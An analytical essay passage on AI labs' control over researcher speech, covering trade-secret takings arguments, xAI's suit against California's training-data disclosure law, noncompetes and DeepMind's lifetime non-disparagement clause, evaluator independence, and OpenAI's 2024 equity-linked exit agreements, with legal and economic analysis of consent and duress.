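The drugmakers' trade association, PhRMA (2026), has asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that the ruling leaves manufacturers unable ever to bring a takings claim over their secrets. In June the Court asked the federal government for its views (Scherer 2026, *Drug-pricing dispute at US Supreme Court raises trade secret disclosure questions*). One question in the petition is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation that their trade secrets will stay secret (SCOTUSblog, *PhRMA v. O'Day*). A frontier lab can argue that it has been much less regulated than a drug company and so had more reason to expect secrecy.

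A lab might also argue that the confidentiality agreement is property, so the state would have to pay for overriding it even where the finding is not a trade secret. The Supreme Court has said that valid contracts are property, but it has also allowed general regulation to override private contracts without compensation. In *Connolly v. Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation* (1986), it let Congress impose new pension liabilities on employers whose agreements had limited what they owed.

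### xAI's challenge in California

xAI has brought the first big test of these ideas in AI. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain personal information. The law took effect on January 1, 2026 and covers systems released since the start of 2022. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets, compels it to speak and is too vague. The next day it posted a limited summary of its own.

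On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block enforcement while the case continued. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) describes his order in detail. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI had argued only in general terms and had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or its methods of cleaning data distinctive. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had posted summaries without going to court, which also didn't help xAI.

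xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the same federal appeals court that decided *Stolfi*, heard argument on November 18. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*. Bernal has paused the case in his own court in the meantime, and developers still have to publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so even a win for xAI would leave the takings question open.

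xAI came closest to success on free speech, where Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would eventually win. That part of the case would be of little use against a publication right. A law that lets researchers publish doesn't make the lab say anything, and it lifts a restriction on somebody else's speech. The takings argument carries over better. The lab would say that it makes no difference whether the state prints the recipe or strips away the legal protection that stopped an employee from printing it, since the secret is gone either way. That seems right, at least for a recipe the lab already has.

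But the March ruling also suggests that a lab would have to identify its secrets precisely. For the paper on hidden failures, it would have to point to the passages that contain the recipe and explain what is distinctive about them, rather than claim that the whole paper was proprietary.

### Future research and secrets already held

Suppose a state creates a publication right that takes effect in January 2028 and covers all risk-related findings, including trade secrets. A lab that developed a recipe in 2026 has a serious claim to compensation because it invested while the law still protected the recipe, as Monsanto did between 1972 and 1978 and the cigarette companies did. A lab that develops a recipe in 2029 knows the rules before it spends the money, so its position is closer to that of a pesticide maker after 1978.

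The date of the research matters more here than the date of the contract. If a researcher signed in 2026 and discovers a fault in 2029, the promise predates the law, but the lab paid for the finding after the law passed. California's law raises the same issue because it also covers systems that companies released before it passed.

Limiting the right to future research would not remove all legal risk. Musser reports that scholars disagree about how far advance notice protects the government. Some think that a company has no claim if nobody promised it secrecy. Others reply that the government cannot make companies give up property rights as a condition of a licence. If a publication right applied to every lab and involved no licence, it would also lack the exchange that helped the government in *Monsanto*.

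A duty to pay would affect the parts of the draft very differently. Suppose the 2026 recipe brings the lab an extra $30 million a year, and rivals would have worked it out in 18 months. Publishing it would then cost the lab about $45 million. Suppose also that news of the hidden failures would lose the lab $80 million in sales.

| What the researcher publishes | Lab's total loss | What the state might owe |
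|---|---|---|
| General finding and edited measurements | $80 million | Nothing |
| The same, plus the 2026 recipe | $125 million | $45 million |
| The same, plus an equally valuable recipe from 2029 | $125 million | Probably nothing |

The $80 million drops out because, under the footnote in *Monsanto*, the lab never owned its customers' ignorance.

A legislature that wanted to include old recipes would need a way to pay for them. The Massachusetts law had none, and Musser gives this as the reason the court struck down the whole statute. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent some disputes over money to arbitration, and the Supreme Court accepted that companies had to go through it before claiming compensation in court. A similar process would let the paper appear while the lab and the state argued about the price. The state might avoid paying if it could show an emergency or a strong public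 health reason, but no court has decided whether a fault in an AI model would qualify.

A publication right would also create a practical problem that the pesticide and drug laws don't have. In Oregon an official decides whether the public interest requires releasing a secret. Under a publication right, a single employee could commit taxpayers to a $45 million bill by publishing one. Few legislatures would accept that. Most would probably either require an official to approve the release of older secrets or leave recipes out of the right. If they left recipes out, most of the remaining disputes would be about measurements that might reveal a recipe, and an arbitrator could settle those one chart at a time.

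## How much say researchers have over the terms

If the lab has no property right in the fact that its model hides failed steps, its case for secrecy depends on the researcher's promise. That promise carries more weight if the researcher had some say over its terms. A researcher can have a great deal of power over salary and hardly any over the confidentiality agreement that comes with it, so the high pay that defenders of these agreements cite doesn't show that the researcher had such a say.

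### Why high pay may not bring better terms

Labs set pay person by person, so if a rival offers a researcher $200,000 more, the recruiter may match it the same day. But a request for a contract clause allowing the researcher to publish safety findings has to go to the legal department. The lawyers have reasons to refuse even if they expect no trouble from the researcher. Colleagues might ask for the same clause, and the company, which reviews everyone's papers, would find it awkward to track who has which rights.

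Standard forms can still suit people who never read them. Schwartz and Wilde (1979) argued in *Intervening in Markets on the Basis of Imperfect Information* that if enough customers compare terms, a seller has to write its form to please them, and everyone else gets the same form. Korobkin (2003) objected in *Bounded Rationality, Standard Form Contracts, and Unconscionability* that people compare only a few features, so sellers improve those and skimp on the rest. A recruit comparing AI labs will look at salary, shares, computing power and colleagues, and can easily overlook a clause about what they may say ten years after leaving.

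Researchers may also find little difference between the terms on offer. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, and all of them have secrets to protect. The biologists in Stern's study could choose a job that let them publish, since most of their offers did. An AI researcher who dislikes every lab's terms can go to a university, but would lose inside access to frontier models.

Asking for a right to speak can also make a bad impression. Imagine a lab with 100 recruits, ten of whom will each publish something that costs it $200,000, but the lab can't tell which ten. Every recruit values the freedom to publish at $40,000 or more. If all 100 asked for it, the average cost to the lab would be $20,000 per recruit, so both sides would be better off if each recruit took a $30,000 pay cut in exchange for the freedom.

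But the lab may believe that only people with something damaging to publish would ask. It will then want a $200,000 pay cut from anyone who raises the subject, or withdraw the offer. The other 90 recruits say nothing, so the lab has no reason to change its mind.

The lab could offer the freedom to everyone without being asked. But if its rivals don't do the same, the lab will attract the people most likely to use it. Once they make up half of its recruits, the average cost rises to $100,000, more than an ordinary recruit would give up for the freedom.

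Aghion and Hermalin (1990) analysed this kind of problem in *Legal Restrictions on Private Contracts Can Enhance Efficiency*. When people choose contract terms partly to influence what the other side thinks of them, a law that removes the choice can make both sides better off. In the example, a compulsory right would cost the lab $2 million and be worth at least $4 million to its recruits. The result depends on the numbers. If 90 of the recruits valued the freedom at only $5,000, as people who don't care about publishing might, the right could easily cost the lab more than it was worth to them. (These totals leave out anyone who would have read the papers.)

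Even researchers who could negotiate the freedom to report faults or a better standard contract have little to gain personally, because the first mostly benefits the model's users and the second mostly benefits colleagues. A higher salary, by contrast, goes to the person who negotiates it. Freeman and Medoff (1984) argued in *What Do Unions Do?* that because everyone in a factory shares the lighting, the heating and the speed of the production line, no single worker has much reason to risk a quarrel over them. They added that a company competing for staff responds most to those who are likely to leave. At an AI lab, those may be the people who care most about pay.

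### What workers do when an employer presents the form

Some of the best evidence on how people come to accept such terms concerns noncompetes. *Noncompete Agreements in the US Labor Force* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2021) reports on a survey of 11,505 people. In 2014, about 18 percent had a noncompete and 38 percent had agreed to one at some point.

Only about 10 percent of those who signed had negotiated over it. Roughly half of the others thought the terms were reasonable, and about two in five assumed they couldn't negotiate. Those who found the terms reasonable had consented in the ordinary sense, but those who assumed they couldn't negotiate might have got better terms by asking.

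About a third of workers with a noncompete first saw it after they had accepted the job. By then, many would have turned down other offers or resigned, which makes refusing much harder. Workers who heard about the noncompete before accepting earned roughly 10 percent more than similar workers without one. Those who heard later had no such advantage and were less satisfied with their jobs. This fits the idea that people can get higher pay for accepting a restriction only if they know about it while they can still turn down the job. But early notice may not be the cause of the higher pay, because employers who are frank about their terms may be better employers in other ways too.

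Workers probably treat confidentiality agreements the same way, since employers often present them alongside noncompetes. They may negotiate these agreements even less often, because they can easily picture a noncompete limiting their next job, while the effect of having to stay silent depends on findings that nobody has made yet. However, the survey covered the whole US labour force, and an AI researcher with several offers is more likely than most workers to have a lawyer read the contract. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the best-paid researchers, though it is better evidence about people who signed the same form without their advantages.

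### Where bargaining power comes from

An employee's main bargaining power is the threat to leave, but noncompetes at Google DeepMind can keep researchers from joining a competitor for up to a year. TechSpot, citing former employees who spoke to Business Insider, reports that people working on high-profile projects such as Google's Gemini models often have six-month noncompetes, and senior researchers may have yearlong ones. heise online's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year* adds that the company keeps paying their salaries during this time and that the length depends partly on the employee's importance. Google has defended the terms as standard, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025).

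Full pay during a noncompete makes the wait more comfortable but doesn't restore the researcher's lost leverage. If a rival offers $500,000 a year more, moving is worth an extra $1.5 million over three years. A yearlong noncompete reduces that to $1 million, and only if the rival keeps the job open. The rival may not, because a researcher who has spent a year away from the newest models has fallen behind.

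Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing* quotes advice from Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director: "don't sign these contracts". That works for someone who has an equally good offer from a company that doesn't use them, or who can move to California, where courts won't enforce a noncompete. London courts will if they consider it reasonable. If two equally talented people worked for Google on the same model, one in each place, the one in California could credibly threaten to join a rival the next week.

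The economist and lawyer Robert Hale built a theory on differences of this kind. In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), he asked why a worker accepts a factory owner's terms. The worker has to eat, but all the food belongs to somebody, and property law forbids taking it. Buying food requires money, which also belongs to somebody. So the worker has to accept the terms of someone who has money, and that person's power depends on the courts and police who would stop the worker from taking food or money.

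Hale thought workers put the same kind of pressure on owners as owners put on them. The law doesn't make anybody work for a factory owner, so the owner can't run the factory without offering enough to attract workers. He called the pressure from both sides coercion and concluded that incomes depend largely on how much coercion the law allows each side to use.

A lab's power has a similar legal basis. The law lets a lab keep people off its premises and servers, ask a court to block a paper's publication and, in Britain, delay a researcher's next job. It also lets the researcher resign and take their general skills with them. Judges and legislators made these rules and could change them. A lab therefore has little ground to object that a publication right would bring the state into a private bargain, because the state already enforces the lab's side of that bargain.

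Libertarians reply that Hale's definition of coercion is too broad. By his definition, a grocer who won't hand over bread without payment is coercing the customer, just like a robber who demands a wallet. But the robber threatens to take something that belongs to the victim, while the grocer only declines to give something away. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that an employer does not coerce someone who takes a miserable job out of fear of hunger. He made an exception for a monopolist who controls something that other people can't live without, such as the only spring in a desert. That exception doesn't cover a job at a frontier lab, which researchers can live without.

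Hale didn't think that coercion was always wrong, so he could accept much of this. His argument refutes the claim that existing terms are neutral, but it doesn't establish which terms would be fair. To decide that, both sides need a view about who was entitled to what before they began to bargain. A libertarian will add that a researcher who agreed to a noncompete and now finds it hard to leave is complaining about their own decision. That is a good answer to someone who read the clause before resigning from their last job, but a poor one to someone who saw it only after accepting the new job, as a third of the workers with noncompetes in the survey did.

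### DeepMind's lifetime clause

Well-paid people may give little attention to a term when they sign it, as the clause that bars some DeepMind staff from criticising Google shows. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, joined the lab in 2023 and worked on routing electricity more efficiently. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she resigned in October 2026 over Google's military contracts with the US and Israel. She then criticised the company publicly, although her contract forbade her from ever doing so.

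She had been ready for Google to fire her over her activism, but "being sued by Google is different", she told Breese (2026) in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*. Google's parent company is worth around $3.5 trillion, so even a researcher with considerable savings could not match its legal budget.

Ette Media's *'Public still unaware of Google's complicity'* (2026) reports that after she left, colleagues checked their own contracts and found similar clauses. If they had to check, the clause probably played little part in their decision to join. They may have read it once and forgotten it, which the law still counts as agreement. But they are unlikely to have weighed a lifelong ban on criticism and decided that the salary made up for it.

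The Washington Post first reported the staff protest on November 3, and most later articles repeat its account. Liguori's interviews are a separate source for the clause and her fear of a lawsuit, but not for what happened inside the company after she left.

Dozens of employees joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*, Wilkins reports. Staff also petitioned their managers to remove it, according to The A.V. Club. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) explains that they wanted Google to change the contracts they had already signed, not just state how it would apply them.

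Google made some concessions. An executive promised UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who had left, and new hires now get a contract without the lifetime ban.

| | While employed | After leaving |
|---|---|---|
| New hires | Ban appears to remain | No ban |
| People with older contracts | Ban remains | Ban remains in the contract, but Google says it won't enforce it |

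Google's assurance gives researchers some protection. Under the English doctrine of promissory estoppel, a court can hold a company to a clear promise not to enforce its contractual rights if somebody has relied on the promise and breaking it would be unfair. But the company may be able to restore those rights by giving reasonable notice. A researcher who leaves in 2035 would also need to prove what an executive said in 2026, perhaps to managers who had never heard of the promise.

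People may obey a clause even when nobody can enforce it. *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) found that workers in states that don't enforce noncompetes still often cited them as a reason for turning down a competitor's offer. Workers who thought a lawsuit was likely were more inclined to do so. Wilkins reports that an anonymous DeepMind employee made a similar point about the lifetime ban, saying that if Google can't enforce it, its purpose is "to basically intimidate people".

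British law also protects some disclosures in the public interest, including those that people make after leaving a job, but it doesn't protect criticism in general. A researcher with a blunt opinion of Google's safety work would need legal advice to find out whether the law protected stating it. Liguori told Ette Media that people should distinguish between "our perception of the boundaries and the real boundaries". She may be right that the real boundaries are wider than her colleagues think, but she had to test them before Google made its promise.

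If Google doesn't intend to enforce the ban against people who leave, it could delete it from the old contracts with little more than paperwork. Keeping the ban lets Google change its mind later and may discourage some people from speaking. The employees have the stronger case, particularly because the clause protects no secrets.

### When the rules tighten later

A lab can restrict publication without changing researchers' contracts, because it runs prepublication review and can replace a generous policy with a strict one.

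Something similar happened at DeepMind. Liguori told Biddle that before she joined, the lab had an "aura of being a research-oriented place". In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, from interviews with seven current and former research scientists, that DeepMind had made its reviews of papers tougher. "Strategic" papers about generative AI now had to wait six months, and researchers had to persuade several members of staff that a paper should be published. The scientists said DeepMind was reluctant to release papers that would help competitors or make Gemini look bad beside other models. DeepMind replied that it was committed to advancing research and that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish.

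DeepMind can defend some of these restrictions more easily than others. A six-month delay lets a company use its own training method before rivals copy it, and the paper still comes out. Reluctance to publish unflattering comparisons is harder to defend because it doesn't protect any method. If a lab withheld the paper on hidden failures because it was embarrassing, users would not be warned about those failures.

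OpenAI's economists had a similar dispute. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that the company had become more cautious about releasing research on the harm AI might do to the economy. At least two of the economists had left, partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocacy arm.

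Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that he didn't think the company should avoid difficult subjects. But he argued that because OpenAI was more than a research institution and was releasing the technology its economists studied, it also had to take responsibility for the results and work on solutions. A spokesperson told Wired that the team's rigorous work helps the public understand where AI brings benefits and where it may cause disruption.

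Kwon's argument is a good reason for a company to publish a proposed remedy alongside a worrying forecast, but a much weaker reason to withhold the forecast until a remedy exists. However, the accounts come largely from unhappy insiders, and managers sometimes turn down papers because the analysis is weak. Outsiders can't judge which explanation is right without reading the papers that OpenAI held back.

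Tightening the rules also weakens the argument that pay has compensated researchers for their silence. The colleague turned down Lab A's extra $200,000 a year in order to publish at Lab B. If Lab B later bars publication too, it gets the same silence without paying the extra $200,000. The colleague could move to Lab A, but might have to sit out a noncompete and give up unvested shares.

This would eventually hurt Lab B if recruits heard about it and stopped believing its promises. A company also needs to be able to change its policies, because a method that was harmless to publish in 2020 could be worth billions by 2025. It could protect people who relied on the old policy by applying the new one only to projects that begin after the change. The company could then stop publishing new projects, but it couldn't block a paper that a researcher had already spent two years on under the old policy.

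### Outside evaluators

Outside evaluators, like researchers, have had to bargain over publication. Frontier labs have begun to let outside organisations study their models and safety practices, sometimes with the evaluator's staff working inside the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". A few days later OpenAI agreed that evaluators should have editorial independence.

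In private negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take proprietary information to rivals. They discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring people placed at one lab from working at another at the same time, which amounts to a limited noncompete. Another person, who knew of earlier dealings with the labs, said the two sides argue about what to cut because information a lab considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to judging a model's risk.

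According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protect confidential information. Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had started receiving "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic said it could not itself release everything relevant to safety, because some of the information would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive.

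The evaluators' experience suggests that weak bargaining by individuals only partly explains restrictive terms. The evaluators are organisations with lawyers and reputations, and the labs still wanted control. Some of that control is reasonable, since an evaluator who has seen a training recipe could leak it just as an employee could.

But evaluators have an advantage over employees, because a lab wants their reports to convince outsiders, who have less reason to believe a report that the lab has edited. An employee's critical paper brings the company no such benefit. Evaluators also risk less by annoying a lab, at least if they meet Anthropic's conditions for independence, which rule out holding equity in the company they evaluate. However, labs choose their evaluators, so one that publishes too freely might not be invited back.

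The arrangement with METR makes it harder to argue that anyone with deep access must leave all publication decisions to the lab. METR's staff can see much of what an employee sees and still tell the public what they conclude about the risks. Anthropic might still be unable to give every employee the same freedom safely. It can discuss redactions with one organisation, which would risk losing access to every lab if it leaked, but doing this with thousands of individual authors would be much harder.

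### Researchers who got better terms

Some researchers negotiate their freedom to publish. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has said that when Facebook recruited him in 2013 to build its AI laboratory, he insisted on staying in New York, keeping his post at New York University and publishing the lab's research. Facebook agreed. Hundreds of less famous researchers then worked under the same open policy, so his demand improved their terms too.

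The policy lasted about as long as the company found it useful. In October 2025 The Information reported that Meta, formerly Facebook, had added another review before its researchers could publish, and that LeCun had considered resigning as chief scientist over it. The following month he announced that he would leave at the end of the year to start his own company. His colleagues had benefited from his bargaining power but had no contractual right of their own to keep what he had won.

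Companies also relax their rules because secrecy makes recruitment difficult. Apple used to forbid its AI researchers to publish, which put off people who wanted an academic reputation. At a conference in December 2016, its new head of AI research, Ruslan Salakhutdinov, announced that its researchers could now publish papers. Apple changed its terms to attract scientists who valued publication, without any law forcing it to, as defenders of free contract would predict.

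Competition for staff does most to help researchers win publication rights when the employer loses little by publishing. Apple was behind in AI research in 2016 and had much to gain from exchanging ideas with academics. A leading lab reveals more to competitors with each paper. A recruit who wants to publish methods may also be satisfied with a policy that still blocks findings about a product's faults.

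Staff who act together avoid some of the problems of asking alone. If 600 people sign a letter, the company can't assume that each one plans to publish something damaging, and each signatory bears only a small part of the risk. In the imaginary lab with 100 recruits, a joint request would lower the price of the right back to $20,000 per recruit.

Google employees have succeeded in getting a contract term removed. In November 2018, about 20,000 of them walked out over the company's handling of sexual harassment. They also objected to a term that sent disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Google dropped the requirement for harassment claims within days and for all employment disputes early the next year, in existing contracts as well as new ones.

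Employees have found it harder to hold the company to a policy. In 2018, after about 4,000 employees protested, Google decided not to renew its work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. It also adopted principles that ruled out AI for weapons and some kinds of surveillance, but removed those commitments in 2025 (Radar Digital). Fortune (2026) judges that employees have lost power since the Maven protest.

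The events of April 2026 support that judgement. More than 600 people signed a petition against a classified AI contract with the Pentagon, Breese reports, but Google signed the contract anyway. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. He later left and admitted in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he could not tell a story of "I defied and then I won". The protest over the lifetime clause was more successful, probably because Google gave up so little by conceding.

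The most dramatic show of strength by employees at an AI lab was over who ran the company, rather than publication or military work. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to take them, and Altman was back within days. The employees could move together, and many owned shares whose value was at risk. A threat to resign over the hidden-failures paper would be much harder to organise, because most of the people who would benefit don't work for the company.

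Researchers are now looking for more permanent forms of influence. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to change AI policy (*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within*, International Business Times, 2026). In May, DeepMind's UK staff launched a bid for what would be the first union at a frontier lab (Nolan, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, 2026). A union could negotiate for everyone without singling out the person who raised the question. But when a British union wins recognition through the statutory procedure, the employer only has to bargain with it over pay, hours and holidays. Google would have to agree separately to discuss what its researchers may say.

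## Making vested equity depend on silence

Researchers have the least say over a term they first see when they are leaving. By then, much of their pay may be in shares or similar units that they can't easily sell without the company's help. Until May 2024, OpenAI used this leverage to get departing staff to promise lifelong silence.

### OpenAI's exit documents

The news site Vox published the documents that month. OpenAI granted its staff profit participation units, which give the holder a share of the company's profits but no vote. Equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay, and staff tended to assume that vested units were as safe as salary they had already been paid.

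But the units came from a holding company whose founding documents gave OpenAI broad power over them. Former employees would lose all their vested units if they didn't sign a "general release" within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero, and it had complete discretion over who could sell.

A general release usually means a promise not to sue over anything that happened during the job. OpenAI's release added a promise never to disparage the company. The 2024 post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a term that made anyone who broke the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". In return for signing, departing employees kept the units they had already earned.

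In two cases that Vox reviewed, the paperwork expired after seven days. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review it, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". People who signed could still lose their equity by breaking the promise later, according to Vox's first report, which the software developer Willison quotes on his blog.

One departing employee refused to sign and consulted a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and told him that unless he signed, he could not take part in future tender offers, which are organised sales in which investors buy shares from a private company's staff. Because OpenAI's units didn't trade on a stock exchange, this would have left him with units he couldn't sell, while the company could still truthfully say it had never taken anyone's equity.

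Signatories also had to keep the terms of the agreement confidential "now and forever". Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether former employees had no criticism or had promised not to voice it. The *Canaries* post listed more than 500 people who may have signed, including some who now worked on AI policy or safety evaluations. It suggested that anyone free of the agreement say so publicly, which would make other people's silence more noticeable. One former employee commented that even after OpenAI released him from the non-disparagement clause, he still couldn't mention that it had existed, and had to ask the company for permission to talk about it.

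Jacob Hilton, another commenter, thought the post exaggerated how much the clause restricted people in policy jobs, because they usually avoid disparaging companies anyway. He may be right about their public statements. But someone reading an official's favourable assessment of OpenAI would still want to know that the official had promised not to write an unfavourable one.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

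Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, left OpenAI in April 2024 without signing. He told the New York Times that his vested equity was worth about $1.7 million, most of his net worth, and that he was prepared to lose all of it. In an online comment, he said the equity was at least 85 percent of his family's wealth.

The confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining still barred him from publishing what he had learned at work. He had risked $1.7 million only to stay free to criticise the company using public information.

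After Vox's first report, Sam Altman apologised. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then found Kwon's signature on a letter telling departing employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their units. Altman had signed the holding company's documents in April 2023. Executives sign many long documents without studying them, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew what they said. Kwon's signature is harder to explain, because the letter made the demand in plain language.

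OpenAI's statement that it never cancelled any units may well be true, but it is weak evidence that the threat was harmless. Most departing employees gave in, according to Vox, and a company doesn't need to carry out a threat against people who have already complied.

On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel vested units, whether or not they had signed, which meant Kokotajlo would keep his. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that the company also said it would release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that it also stopped the company from criticising the employee. CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies* (2024) reports that OpenAI changed its rules on stock sales in June.

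| Term | What OpenAI withdrew in 2024 | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling vested units | The threat to cancel, even for people who hadn't signed | – |
| Non-disparagement | The clause in standard exit papers, and most past promises | Mutual clauses |
| Selling units | Lower sale limits for former staff, their exclusion for joining a competitor, and forced buyouts | Priority for current staff when too many people want to sell |
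| Confidentiality | Nothing | The agreement that staff sign when they join |

In some release emails, OpenAI told former employees that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than cancelling it. Other emails released people only from their promises not to disparage the company or recruit its staff. A former employee now at METR pointed out that the original agreement required both sides to sign any changes, so the legal status of an email was unclear.

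Kelsey Piper, who wrote the Vox reports, was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the agreement. About half a dozen people she had spoken to earlier told her that OpenAI had released them. Apart from people with mutual clauses, she knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and was still waiting to be released. In August, Altman said the company had "voided" both the non-disparagement terms and its right to cancel equity, according to Press Herald (2024). OpenAI's letter to senators, which NDTV describes, still allowed for exceptions on non-disparagement.

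### Threats and offers

Nozick's views on free exchange otherwise suit employers, but his distinction between threats and offers in "Coercion" (1969) makes it hard to argue that the people who signed the agreement consented because they were well paid and could read it. A threat makes refusing worse for someone than it would otherwise have been, while an offer makes accepting better. A rational person is normally glad to receive an offer but would rather not have received a threat.

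Suppose a researcher leaves a lab with $3 million in vested equity. The lab demands a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and the researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance it will cancel the equity of anyone who refuses. The expected cost of refusing is 30 percent of $3 million, or $900,000. Now suppose the equity is safe and the lab offers a new payment of $500,000 for the same promise. A researcher who refuses goes without the $500,000 but keeps the $3 million.

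The table shows what three researchers would do if they cared only about the average outcome. It compares their position with one in which they keep the equity and owe the lab nothing.

| Value of being free to criticise | Under the threat | Under the offer |
|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | Signs and is $200,000 worse off | Signs and is $300,000 better off |
| $700,000 | Signs and is $700,000 worse off | Refuses and is no worse off |
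| $1,200,000 | Refuses and is $900,000 worse off on average | Refuses and is no worse off |

The threat leaves all three researchers worse off, while the offer hurts none of them. The threat also silences the researcher in the middle row, who would have turned down the offer of half a million dollars.

The $900,000 figure is probably too low for someone in Kokotajlo's position. If the equity makes up 85 percent of the researcher's wealth, and losing a given percentage of wealth hurts equally at any level of wealth, a 30 percent risk of losing the equity is as bad as a certain loss of about $1.5 million. With that figure, the researcher in the bottom row would sign too.

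Threatening 500 departing employees also costs the lab almost nothing if they sign. Paying each of them $500,000 for their silence would cost $250 million, so a lab that had to pay would think about whose silence it needed.

The former employee at METR was fairly sure they had never thought about losing equity, and others might say the same, particularly if they signed without reading closely. The former employee thought confidentiality agreements and labs' informal power over colleagues did more to discourage criticism.

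The calculation also assumes that the $3 million already belongs to the researcher. A lab could argue that nobody fully earns the equity until they sign the release. On that view, the researcher leaves with nothing, and the lab is offering $3 million for a signature, six times the $500,000. The money and the promise are the same in both descriptions, so whether the researcher faced a threat depends on the baseline, meaning what they owned before signing.

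In an example of Nozick's, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one morning to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to behave. Nozick thought that here we should use the baseline the slave would prefer, which is not being beaten at all. A lab's treatment of its staff is nothing like slavery, but the same reasoning explains why OpenAI couldn't turn a threat into an offer by sending everybody the same letter for years. To defend the letter, the lab has to show that researchers were never entitled to the equity without signing.

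### The legal objections

Much of the legal dispute is also about whether the employee already owned the equity. Contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return, which lawyers call consideration. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen had agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 or $60. Once there, they refused to work for less than $100, and the company's superintendent agreed to pay it. A federal appeals court held that the company didn't owe the increase, because the men had promised only the work they already owed. Like the fishermen, a lab that lets researchers keep equity they already own in return for silence is offering only what it already owes.

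A lab can easily avoid this objection, because courts seldom ask whether the researcher received fair value. A small new payment might be enough, or a promise by the lab not to criticise the researcher. The mutual clauses that OpenAI kept are therefore probably the most likely to hold up in court. In California, a written release of legal claims needs no new consideration, so a court could uphold a researcher's promise not to sue but strike out the promise not to criticise.

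Economic duress is a better description of what happened, but harder to prove. A California court accepted the claim in *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984). A developer owed an excavation company about $72,000 and offered $50,000 if the company gave up the rest. The company signed because it was close to ruin, then sued. The court set the release aside, reasoning that a wrongful act can amount to duress if it leaves a reasonably prudent person with no reasonable alternative.

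A researcher could say the same about a threat to cancel earned pay within seven days. The lab would reply that the researcher had savings and could have hired a lawyer and sued. OpenAI did change its position when one departing employee sought legal advice. The seven-day period may also have been lawful, since California requires employers to give employees only five business days to consult a lawyer about a separation agreement. The researcher's argument is stronger if nearly all their wealth was in the equity.

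Section 206.5 of California's Labor Code bars an employer from requiring a worker to release a claim to wages that are due unless it has already paid those wages. A release that violates this rule is void. To use the rule, a researcher would have to persuade a court that vested equity counts as wages and that the lab owed it.

*Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009) offers some support to both employees and labs. A stockbroker had taken part of his pay in shares that he would lose if he resigned within two years. He resigned early, and the California Supreme Court upheld the forfeiture because he hadn't met the plan's conditions and so hadn't earned the shares. This suggests that an employee who has met every condition has earned them. But if the plan's terms define what counts as earning the shares, a lab can make signing a release one of the conditions.

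The strongest regulatory objection comes from Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator. The rule forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. In 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements, and US Senator Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stifling legally protected disclosures to regulators. Whistleblower Network News, an advocacy site, says the rule also covers private companies.

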